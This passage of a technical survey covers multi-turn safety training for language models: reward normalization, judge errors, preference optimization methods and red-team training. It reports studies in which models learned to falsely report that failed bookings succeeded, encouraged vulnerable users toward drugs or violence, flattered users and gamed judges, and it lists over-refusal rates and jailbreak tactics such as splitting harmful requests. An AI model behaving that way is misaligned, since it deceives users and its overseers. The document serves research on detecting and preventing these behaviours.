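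Belaire and colleagues also prove that drawing hypotheses this way never lowers the critic's average score. With two hypotheses scored 1 and 2, for example, the draw picks the second 73% of the time, which raises the average from 1.5 to 1.73. The proof covers only the critic's estimates, so it doesn't guarantee safety if the critic is wrong.

### When one reward drowns another

A trainer who scores both safety and helpfulness has to combine the scores into one advantage. For example, a user with a real illness might ask about combining two medicines, and the judge scores the reply 0 or 1 for safety and 0 to 10 for helpfulness. GRPO normally adds the two scores and then normalizes the sum.

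| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Advantage, sum normalized | Advantage, each normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, refers the user to a pharmacist | 1 | 2 | −1.51 | −0.88 |
| Partial and safe | 1 | 5 | −0.30 | +0.21 |
| Full and safe | 1 | 8 | +0.90 | +1.31 |
| Full, with a dangerous dose | 0 | 9 | +0.90 | −0.64 |

When the two rewards are added together, the dangerous reply ties for the highest advantage because helpfulness varies over a much wider range than the other reward. Normalizing each reward separately gives both the same spread, and the dangerous reply drops below average.

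Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose this separate normalization in *GDPO*, followed by rescaling across the whole batch so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger. They point out that GRPO loses information even when all rewards use the same scale. If one of two replies fails on both rewards, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it succeeds on one reward or on both. Before rescaling, GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage for succeeding on both as for succeeding on one.

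Separate normalization does not help when two rewards are exact opposites. The paper reports that GDPO produces nonzero advantages for three replies that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but with equal weights the two sets of normalized scores cancel exactly. The same would happen on harmful requests if the trainer rewarded both refusing and giving users what they ask for.

Like GRPO, GDPO enlarges noise in the judge's scores, so noise in the helpfulness scores can have the same spread as a real difference in safety.

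The trainer can also set priorities by weighting the rewards, but Liu and colleagues found that a model may keep optimizing the easier reward even when its weight is lower. A gate, which counts the easier reward only if the more important one reaches a threshold, worked better in their experiments. With a gate on safety, the dangerous reply in the example would earn no helpfulness reward. GDPO did better than GRPO in their tests of tool use, mathematics and coding, but they did not test safety.

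AdvGRPO, the alternating attacker–defender system, uses GDPO for safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared GDPO with a weighted sum and found that WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.8% of the time with GDPO and 30.4% with the weighted sum. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 5.4 and 14.9 points, and the 8.6-point difference is slightly less than one standard error. HarmBench attacks succeeded 4.9% of the time with GDPO and 5.9% with the weighted sum, while compliance with safe XSTest prompts was 95.6% and 96.8%, respectively.

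Even a clear result would not have shown that GDPO stops helpfulness from outweighing safety in the defender's training. Each group of defender replies answers either a harmful or a harmless request and gets only the reward for that kind of request, so GDPO never has two rewards to separate within a group. The attacker, however, has several rewards at once. Any benefit to the defender therefore probably came from a better attacker or from the rescaling across the batch.

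### Errors in the judge

A judge's random mistakes make training noisier, but repeatable mistakes are worse because the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Exploiting such mistakes is one form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the trainer intended.

One simple way to game the reward is to switch languages. A judge that reads English well may give a harmful answer in another language a high safety score, and a policy that almost never refuses may sample such an answer before it samples a refusal. For requests in English, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to zero if more than 30% of the letters in the reply are non-Latin. This rule covers replies in Chinese or Russian but not in French, which uses the Latin script.

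The scoring formula can also push the policy somewhere unintended. For harmful requests, AdvGRPO's judge gives a reply up to 10 points each for matching the user's intent (a), harmful content (c) and detail (d). The defender's reward is

$$1 - \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

The defender earns 1 for an off-topic refusal with a = 0, but only 0.5 for a reply with no harmful content if the judge gives it full marks for intent and detail. The formula can reward a bare refusal more than detailed, safe information on the same subject. The tutor in *SaFeR-Steer* favors the detailed, safe reply instead.

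*ShallowDefend* blocks two more shortcuts. Its model writes a decision to comply or refuse before each reply, and the reward depends on that decision. The model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and nothing else, so an empty reply earns zero. The model also learned to use up a length limit shared across the whole conversation by writing long answers to the easy early messages, which left no space for the hard ones. A separate limit for each turn removed the incentive.

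### The user's approval as the reward

A simulated user can also rate the assistant's replies, and the trainer can use those ratings as the reward. Developers of real products get a similar signal from thumbs-up ratings. However, people sometimes approve of answers that harm them.

In an early demonstration, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They used KTO, a method that learns from individual examples labeled good or bad instead of from pairs. In each round, the current model held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the model trained on the best-rated and worst-rated ones.

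In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when told about the error, and the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to go back to drugs, violence or theft. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model almost always behaved well in most settings. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behavior.

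Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background notes. It gave them harmful encouragement but behaved appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users would hide nearly all of the harm.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on safety benchmarks. Before training, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it flagged as harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

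The conversations had only one or two turns. Exploratory training over up to ten steps was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to a weak optimizer. The study therefore does not show how manipulation develops over a long conversation.

### Larger models and vulnerable users

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, asked which models are most likely to exploit such users. They adapted three of the earlier settings and used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each exchange had one user message and one reply, and half of the users were gameable.

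Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be. For a gameable user, its instructions might say that the user wants to drink and is looking for a justification. Each run lasted 300 steps, with two user messages per step and five sampled replies to each, and there were three runs for each combination of model and setting. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 10. The main measure was the gap

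$$\text{harm to gameable users} - \text{harm to other users}$$

at its highest point during training. In the political setting, "harm" meant adopting the user's politics uncritically.

The table shows rank correlations between this gap and the model's size or general capability. A correlation near +1 means that larger or more capable models exploited gameable users more.

| Setting | Assistant's role | Sign that the user is gameable | Correlation with size | Correlation with capability |
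|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing personal problems | Therapist | Traits stated in notes | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| First-time risky choices | General assistant | Validation-seeking style | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political questions | General assistant | Entrenched style | +0.72 | +0.76 |

Larger models were safer as therapists but more exploitative as general advisers, even though users in both settings were considering something harmful. The political result is less certain, because leaving out just one model could reduce the correlation with model size to as little as 0.12.

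To find out why the first two settings differed, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general-advice setting in three steps. Telling the assistant it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and exploitation. Adding descriptions of vulnerable users changed the result only slightly, with a lot of variation. When they also gave both kinds of user the same writing style, the correlations came close to those in the original therapy setting. Larger models seem better both at following an explicit reason for caution and at noticing and exploiting a subtle sign of what the user wants to hear.

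The link between harm and reward also varied by setting. In replies to gameable users, the harm score accounted for 65% of the variation in reward in the political setting, 29% in general advice and only 5% in therapy. Therapy models could raise their reward by asking questions and avoiding stock warnings and refusals, and the larger ones reached high rewards with little harm. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may come from the replies these models happened to write.

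Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection in the therapy setting to earlier safety training, which leaves few harmful replies for on-policy training to reinforce. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chat or safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. But these are only two models, and they differ from the chat models in more than safety training. The suggestion that off-policy training would remove the protection rests on comparisons with other studies, since Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with GRPO.

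This protection can fail late in training. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no gap for the first half of training, then developed a larger one than the two smallest Qwen models. Samples from the models before training did not predict which would become exploitative. One safety benchmark, which tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), was a strong predictor in the general-advice setting but not in the therapy setting.

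Three of the researchers checked the harm ratings on 150 replies. The judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but it rated harmful advice as less harmful than they did. The reward model is harder to validate. Its scores fell within one point of Claude Sonnet 4.6's only 11.6% of the time, so "satisfaction" partly reflects one small model's preferences.

### When the policy cannot tell who wants approval

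In these two studies, the assistant had some clue to which users were gameable. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when it has few such clues. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in full conversations with simulated users, and the reward was the user's emotional state at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%.

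They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters the forum had judged at fault. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised it by about 3 points.

The model distinguished at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but it endorsed both groups more often. In runs with 24.6% or 50% validation seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose nearly as much when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11.1 points) as when they made no request (12.7 points).

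The reward taught the model to give unwarranted approval. The model gave it to all users when their goals were hidden, but mostly to validation seekers when the training conversations stated each user's goal, as in the study by Williams and colleagues.

### Judges, hidden checks and rewards without approval

An independent judge used in place of the user's approval can pick up the same bias from the conversation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a language model's rating of the dialogue. The judge was not given the user's goal, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Raising the share of validation seekers from 0% to 50% still increased endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the emotion reward. The judge could read the user's pleased or disappointed replies, and its ratings closely followed the emotion scores.

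Hiding the user's later reactions from the judge might remove more of the bias, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The judge's instructions can also cause the problem, even without a user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that when model-written rubrics described supportiveness as validation, deference or avoiding correction, GRPO could amplify that preference into measurable agreement.

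A judge also needs information that the user lacks. If it can see the tool's error message, it can catch an assistant that falsely reports a successful booking. To catch an assistant that talks the user out of the trip, the judge also needs a rule about that behavior, which the trainer may not think to write until the behavior appears.

Checks left out of the reward can find such substitutes because the policy isn't directly trained to satisfy them. Standard benchmarks are poor checks here, and they missed most of the change in the studies by Williams and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Comparing replies to matched users who want to hear different things works better, as does splitting the results by whether the user is actually at fault. Trainers should also examine conversations from the training distribution, since a model that targets 2% of users may behave normally in a general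 test. If trainers use a check to choose which model to keep, however, repeated selection will start to favor models that pass it by chance or evasion.

For some safety decisions, the trainer can compute the reward without approval or a judge. In *ShallowDefend*, every training conversation is generated from a seed known to be harmful or benign, so a program compares the model's written decision at the final turn with the correct one. Llama-3.1-8B had an average safety score of 90.4% when trained with this rule and 92.9% when trained with a judge's reward. Qwen3-8B did better with the rule, scoring 93.4% compared with 87.6%.

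Flattery or pressure from the user cannot raise the score such a rule gives. But the rule checks only the decision, so a curt refusal scores the same as a useful one. There is also no single correct decision to check for when the assistant could either refuse or offer a safe alternative, and *ShallowDefend* includes the safe alternative only in the version with a judge. Qwen3-8B refused 26.4% of safe XSTest prompts after training with the rule and 16.8% after training with the judge, while the two rates were almost equal for Llama.

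## Preference optimization over whole conversations

A trainer who has no reliable reward for a conversation can ask a judge which of two conversations is better. DPO trains a model on such comparisons between single replies. Extending it to whole conversations is harder because they also contain the user's messages, which the assistant influences but does not write.

### Why comparing last replies falls short

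If DPO compares only final replies, the earlier replies are part of the prompt, and the loss doesn't include their probability. In the doctor's letter example, the model would therefore get no direct training on whether to write the list.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, have a judge compare two finished conversations that began the same way, rather than two replies at every turn. They argue that the value of a reply often depends on what happens next. If a chatbot lacks the information to answer well, asking for details may be better than answering at once, but the judge can't tell until it sees the user's response and what the chatbot does with it.

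The DPO formula does not carry over exactly to such pairs. Suppose the trainer wants to maximize the reward r(τ) for a finished conversation τ, minus the usual penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the reference model. Let π* be the best policy for this goal, and let V*(s) be the penalized return it can expect from history s. At each turn, π* satisfies

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,y_t\big] - V^*(s_t)$$

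After the last turn, V* is simply the reward r(τ). Adding up the turns gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r(\tau) - V^*(s_1) - \sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,y_t\big]\Big)$$

When we subtract the equations for two conversations with the same opening, V*(s₁) cancels, just as the prompt-only term cancels in ordinary DPO, but the last sum remains. It measures how much better or worse the user's actual messages made the outlook than the assistant could have expected. It is zero only if the user's messages never change the outlook by chance, for example because the conversation so far fully determines them.

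A trainer who applies DPO to whole conversations anyway credits the assistant for chance differences in the user's behavior. For example, the assistant might word the same good refusal in two ways. After one version the user happens to leave, and after the other the user presses on and eventually gets the letter. The judge prefers the first conversation, so training favors the first wording. Training on many pairs would average out much of this noise, but the DPO formula would still lack the exact justification it has for single replies.

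### MTPO: a policy that no other policy beats

Lang and colleagues' multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO) accounts for the user's randomness by estimating expected outcomes. It also drops the assumption that each conversation has a score that explains the judge's choices.

Preferences can go in circles, which no set of scores can represent. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, point out that this often happens when one averages the choices of many people. Suppose judges prefer assistant A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No single assistant is best, but one that imitates each of the three a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any of them. MTPO looks for a policy of this kind:

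$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers a conversation held by π to one held by π′. A policy wins half the time against itself, so a solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Both players using this policy is a Nash equilibrium. Lang and colleagues add a penalty for deviating from a reference policy μ, which makes the equilibrium unique.

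In each iteration, the current policy π_t plays against itself, and every reply changes in probability according to how well it does:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s) \;\propto\; \mu(y\mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(y\mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q_t(s,y)}$$

Here α is the strength of the penalty and η is the learning rate. Q_t(s, y) is the chance that a conversation continuing from history s with reply y beats a separate conversation that the same policy holds, minus the expected penalties. The separate conversation starts from the opening, not from s. For example, if the assistant has already supplied the list, even a conversation that ends in a refusal is compared with conversations in which the assistant never wrote a list.

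Lang and colleagues proved that the policy itself converges to the equilibrium, not just an average of the policies from all iterations. The distance, measured as a KL divergence over whole conversations, is at most

$$\frac{32\,H\,B^2}{\alpha^2\,(t+1)}$$

after t iterations, where B is a limit on the size of the Q-values. With ten turns, α = 0.1 and B = 1, the bound falls below 1 only after about 32,000 iterations. The theorem therefore shows that the method heads to the right place, but gives little idea of how many iterations a trainer would need. It also assumes that the trainer can compute Q exactly for every history. The version for language models estimates Q with a critic and leaves out the term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

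### The teacher and the student

To test MTPO, Lang and colleagues built a setting in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. For example, the student might learn best through discussion while the teacher prefers to lecture. Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, wrote example conversations, and two small T5 models were trained on them, one to play each role. Only the teacher model was trained further, in conversations of about ten turns. The judge's criteria were clear explanations and a student who felt free to ask questions.

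The next table shows how often Gemini Ultra rated teachers trained with MTPO-τ above teachers trained in other ways. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO in which the policy plays against a blend of the current and reference policies. Each figure comes from 1,000 conversations.

| Opponent | 770 million parameters (%) | 3 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| RLHF with judgments of single replies | 72.3 | 95.1 |
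| RLHF with judgments of whole conversations | 71.2 | 86.1 |

The published results also list the second comparison from the opponent's side. For the larger model, that entry implies 93.1% instead of 95.1%, a difference too small to matter here.

The benefit of judging whole conversations is clearest when both teachers use RLHF. The teacher trained on whole conversations beat the one trained on single replies 54.8% of the time at the smaller size and 82.0% at the larger. A third baseline, which continued the conversation after each of two replies and then judged the endings, also did worse than the teacher trained on whole conversations, perhaps because its estimates described an old policy and became inaccurate as the teacher changed. With a smaller model as judge, the multi-turn RLHF teacher beat the RLHF version of this baseline in 59% of comparisons.

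Gemini Ultra supplied both the training preferences and these verdicts, so the experiment measures how well the teachers learned one model's preferences about teaching. Lang and colleagues say that matching this model was the goal.

They also trained a car dealer to sell at a high price, using the sale price as an objective score. With exact feedback, ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 using only comparisons. MTPO scored 58.6 and RLHF scored 53.2 when both had to learn a model of the feedback from stored preference data. Neither experiment included a user whom the assistant should refuse.

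Wu and colleagues later had the judge compare the two conversations after every turn instead, and trained the policy to maximize the total of these verdicts. They argue that this gives more information about which turns were good. It may also bring back some of the difficulty of judging a reply before its effects are visible, although the total also includes later verdicts. Their algorithm, OMPO, needs a number of updates proportional to 1/ε to get within ε of an equilibrium, while earlier methods, including MTPO, by their account need a number proportional to 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 updates compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

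### Deriving REFUEL

MTPO needs a critic about as large as the policy. REFUEL does without one by branching, which means restarting from a shared history and generating two continuations. Gao and colleagues derived the method from a goal much like the one behind DPO. In iteration t, the new policy should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(s,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

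Here Q_t(s, y) is the expected final reward if the assistant gives reply y after history s and the current policy π_t then finishes the conversation. The penalty measures drift from π_t, so the reference changes with the policy in each iteration. A larger η allows a larger change.

For a fixed history, the best solution multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its Q-value:

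$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,Q_t(s,y)}}{Z(s)}$$

Z(s) is the normalizing term that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require the Q-value of every possible reply. Taking logarithms and solving for Q gives

$$Q_t(s,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln Z(s) + \ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}\right)$$

Now let the policy write a second reply y′ to the same history. Z(s) is the same for both, so it disappears when we subtract:

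$$Q_t(s,y) - Q_t(s,y') = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right)$$

The Q-values are still unknown, but the trainer can estimate their difference by finishing both conversations. If their final rewards are r and r′, then r − r′ equals the difference in Q-values on average. REFUEL fits the policy to this number by least squares:

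$$\mathcal{L} = \left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right) - (r-r')\right]^2$$

Least squares works here because the best prediction under a squared loss is the average of the targets. Randomness in what the user says enters the loss only through r and r′, and it averages out over many branches. The only reply probabilities in the loss are those of the two replies at the branching point. Later replies affect the rewards, but the model is trained on replies at those turns when a branch starts there.

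### One update with numbers

Suppose the user in the doctor's letter example has just said that their job depends on the letter. The policy writes two replies, both of which decline the request. Reply A also offers to draft an honest message to the employer, while reply B includes the list of what such letters contain. The policy and the simulated user then finish both conversations, and the judge scores the conversation with A at 0.9 and the one with B at 0.3.

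With η = 0.5, the log-probability of A should rise by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.3 relative to that of B. The odds of A against B should therefore grow by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35. If B was initially twice as likely as A, these odds go from 0.5 to about 0.67.

Partway through the update, the log-probability of A may have risen by 0.10 and that of B fallen by 0.05. The prediction in the loss is then 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3, the target is 0.6, and the squared error is 0.09. Training widens the gap between the two changes until the prediction reaches the target, and narrows it if the prediction overshoots. DPO has no such target for a single pair, because widening the gap always lowers its loss.

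REFUEL also uses the size of the difference. Suppose that, when the trainer repeats this branch with other users, A's conversation scores 0.6 more than B's half the time and 0.2 less the other half. The average difference is 0.2, so REFUEL still moves toward A, with a target of 0.1 for the log-probabilities. DPO would count equal wins for A and B and learn no preference between them. However, if the judge can rank conversations but the sizes of its score differences are arbitrary, REFUEL will fit those arbitrary sizes too.

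### What the guarantee requires

Gao and colleagues proved that REFUEL can nearly match any policy that its training conversations cover. The remaining gap grows in proportion to the number of turns H. One part of the gap shrinks with more iterations, and the other depends on how accurately the policy fits the differences in Q-values.

Coverage means that the policy in training must already have a reasonable chance of reaching the same histories and writing the same replies as an ideal policy. If the ideal policy always refuses at some point where the current one refuses 1% of the time, the mismatch in replies alone is a factor of 100. The bound uses the square root of this mismatch, so the part due to fitting errors can become ten times larger. If the current policy never refuses there, the theorem offers no guarantee. Branching shows which of two sampled replies was better, but it cannot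 supply a good reply that the policy never samples.

### REFUEL's results by turn

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it for two iterations with Llama-3.1-70B-it as the simulated user, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the finished conversations. For each conversation, the program picked a random length from one to five turns, then branched at a random turn within that length. Early turns therefore got most of the training, with about 46% of branches starting at the first turn and only 4% at the fifth.

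The aim was helpfulness, and the prompts came from UltraInteract, a dataset of complex reasoning tasks. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's conversations to those of the original Llama-3-8B-it on 500 test prompts. REBEL, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, uses the same squared loss for single replies.

| Model or training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
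|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-it, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| DPO, stored history and stored last replies | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO, stored history, new last replies | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO, new history, new last replies | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL, new history, new last replies | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
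| REFUEL, first iteration | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| REFUEL, second iteration | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

DPO on stored conversations made the model worse than it was before training. REFUEL did best from the third turn on, although DPO with new histories was slightly ahead on the first turn. The model trained with REFUEL also had higher win rates than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-it on the fourth and fifth turns, but its average win rate over all five turns was 4.6 points lower.

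Four of the conditions separate the effect of new histories from the effect of training earlier replies. All four use the squared loss and sample new replies from the current policy.

| Average win rate (%) | Training on the last reply only | Training on a reply at any turn |
|---|---|---|
| Stored history | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| New history from the current policy | 54.2 | 56.6 |

Using up-to-date histories and rewarding early replies for later results each added about 2.5 points to the helpfulness win rate, with or without the other. These effects are small. With 500 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model received the same prompts.

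In a second experiment, the user's questions came from stored conversations and did not depend on the assistant's replies. REFUEL again had the highest win rate, with 82.8% on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations and 79.6% on UltraInteract, against 80.2% and 73.4% for the best alternative. Branching at any turn of a stored history, which had worked fairly well with the simulated user, reached only 34.4% on UltraInteract. Training early replies can evidently hurt performance when the histories come from another source.

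### MTSA: the same loss for safety

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used REFUEL's loss to train models against a hostile user. The method, multi-turn safety alignment, also trains the red-team model.

The red-team model started as Zephyr-7B and was trained on 100 synthetic attacks, chosen from 400 for variety. Some attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, some used role play, some asked for the opposite of what the attacker wanted, and others combined these approaches. Before each message, the red-team model writes an assessment of the conversation and a plan, so that the message responds to the assistant's last reply.

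Training then runs for three rounds, each with 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts:

1. The red-team model and the assistant hold conversations of up to five turns.
2. The program restarts some of these conversations partway through and generates alternative replies and alternative attacks, each followed by a new ending.
3. Reward models score the endings. The assistant's score combines safety and helpfulness, and the red-team model earns reward for unsafe answers and for varied attacks.
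4. The assistant trains with REFUEL's squared loss, and the red-team model trains with DPO on pairs of its own messages.

The pairs consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring continuations, whereas REFUEL's derivation uses two independently sampled replies, so random variation in the user's reactions averages out. Selecting the extremes gives a stronger training signal but exaggerates the difference between replies. Even when several replies are equally good, the user reacts differently to each, so the best and worst scores show a clear gap every time.

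### Rewriting in the first round

In the first round, the model produced too few safe replies to learn from, so Guo and colleagues gave it a safety prompt, had it rewrite its harmful replies, and continued the conversation from the rewritten versions. In later rounds, the safe replies came from the model's own samples. The published pseudocode doesn't entirely match this description, because it shows the rewriting step in every round.

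A rewritten reply comes from the model with an extra instruction, not from the policy in training, so the first round is not purely on-policy. The subtraction still removes Z(s), because it works for any two replies to the same history. But the policy may assign the rewritten reply a very low probability, and REFUEL guarantees accuracy only on replies the policy tends to produce. Rewriting does supply good behavior that sampling would rarely find. The supervised warm start in *SaFeR-Steer* and the borrowed refusals in *CHASE* serve the same purpose.

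### What MTSA achieved

Guo and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B after each round. The first row of the table uses the red-team model from the third round as the attacker, with 200 harmful goals. ActorAttack and RedQueen are multi-turn attacks that were not used in training.

| Test on Zephyr-7B | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's own attacker, success (%) | 74.5 | 42.5 | 30.5 | 23.5 |
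| ActorAttack, success (%) | 43.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| RedQueen, success (%) | 57.5 | 31.0 | 24.5 | 19.5 |
| General ability, MT-Bench (1–10) | 6.76 | 6.72 | 6.74 | 6.78 |

The trained attacker's success rate fell by about 68%, and the success rates of the two unseen attacks fell by 71% and 66%, so the assistant had learned to resist more than the attacker it trained against. Llama-2-7B-chat also improved, with the success rate of MTSA's attacker falling from 50.5% to 24.0%.

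About 63% of Zephyr's improvement against MTSA's attacker came in the first round, which used rewritten replies. The second and third rounds, in which the model supplied its own safe replies, cut attack success by another 19 points. It is hard to say how much the on-policy part contributed, since the first round of any training tends to bring the largest gain.

Two earlier methods that also alternate between attack and defense, MART and HARM, left Zephyr with attack success rates of 48.5% and 52.5%. The attacker in that test had been trained against MTSA's models, so those models had been trained against earlier versions of it, unlike the MART and HARM models. MTSA also did better on CoSafe, an existing set of multi-turn conversations, with 18.8% harmful answers compared with about 26.8% for each of the other two methods.

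Guo and colleagues report conflicting results on over-refusal. In their main results, Zephyr's rate of mistaken refusals on XSTest fell from 28.3% to 23.1%, but their discussion of a separate comparison gives a 5.62% increase in over-refusal. Both results could be true of different tests or models, but Guo and colleagues do not reconcile them.

The results also do not extend to long conversations. The training conversations had at most five turns, and the red-team model became less effective beyond that. The average toxicity score of the replies to its attacks peaked at 3.49 on the third turn and fell to 2.15 by the eighth.

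### Multi-turn DPO on stored pairs

Some methods train replies at several turns without generating new conversations during training. MUSE-D, from *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), collects its preference pairs from an automated search for attacks. The search builds a tree of possible conversations with a target model. After each turn, it sends the model the harmful question directly to check whether the model would now answer.

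The search counts how many attempts passed through each branch of the tree and how many of those succeeded. If 6 of 10 attempts that passed through a certain reply ended in a harmful answer, that reply has a risk of 0.6. MUSE-D takes the replies whose risk is above a threshold, along with the harmful answers, and has the model rewrite each one more safely. Standard DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite. The list in the doctor's letter example could therefore become a training case even though it contains no forgery.

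MUSE-D uses the outcome of a conversation to choose which replies to correct, but not to judge the corrections. Its search never continues the conversation after a rewritten reply, so it doesn't test whether the safer-looking reply would have stopped the attack. REFUEL continues the conversation to the end from each of two alternative replies and compares the results.

Yan and colleagues collected the pairs with Llama-3-8B and also used them to train two other models. Each cell below gives the attack success rate for the original model, the model after standard DPO, and the model after MUSE-D.

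| Model | Chain of Attack (%) | ActorAttack (%) | MUSE's own attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 14.0 / 4.0 / 1.0 | 36.0 / 3.5 / 1.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.0 / 3.5 / 3.0 | 13.0 / 4.5 / 4.0 | 44.5 / 7.0 / 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0 / 20.0 / 16.5 | 57.0 / 38.5 / 14.5 | 78.5 / 54.5 / 47.5 |

Standard DPO produced most of the improvement in the Llama models, which left little room for MUSE-D to add more. Qwen gained less from DPO, and the extra pairs from earlier turns helped it most against ActorAttack. Qwen also remained far more vulnerable than the Llama models to MUSE's own attack. This may be because the stored conversations reflect Llama's behavior, but Qwen was also much less safe to begin with.

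A developer can inspect stored pairs before training and reuse them for several models. But the pairs go out of date as the model changes, and the attacks do not adapt, so Yan and colleagues suggest online reinforcement learning and repeated adversarial training as next steps.

### An independent comparison

The MTSA and MUSE-D papers each compare their method with DPO, but under different conditions. *ShallowDefend* tests all three methods with the same training data. The safety figures are averages over five multi-turn tests, and the refusal figures come from the safe prompts in XSTest.

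| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: safe (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: refusals (%) | Qwen3-8B: safe (%) | Qwen3-8B: refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 10.0 | 46.1 | 7.2 |
| Supervised, on safe dialogues | 75.9 | 14.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| DPO | 69.4 | 10.4 | 80.2 | 26.0 |
| MTSA | 69.2 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 38.4 |
| MUSE-D | 67.2 | 8.4 | 85.7 | 20.4 |

On Llama, neither of the multi-turn methods, MTSA and MUSE-D, made the model safer than plain DPO, and supervised training beat all three. On Qwen, MTSA scored 4.6 points higher than DPO on safety, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts was also 12.4 points higher, whereas MUSE-D did better than DPO on both measures. Because the ranking depends so much on the model, these results give no general reason to prefer the multi-turn methods.

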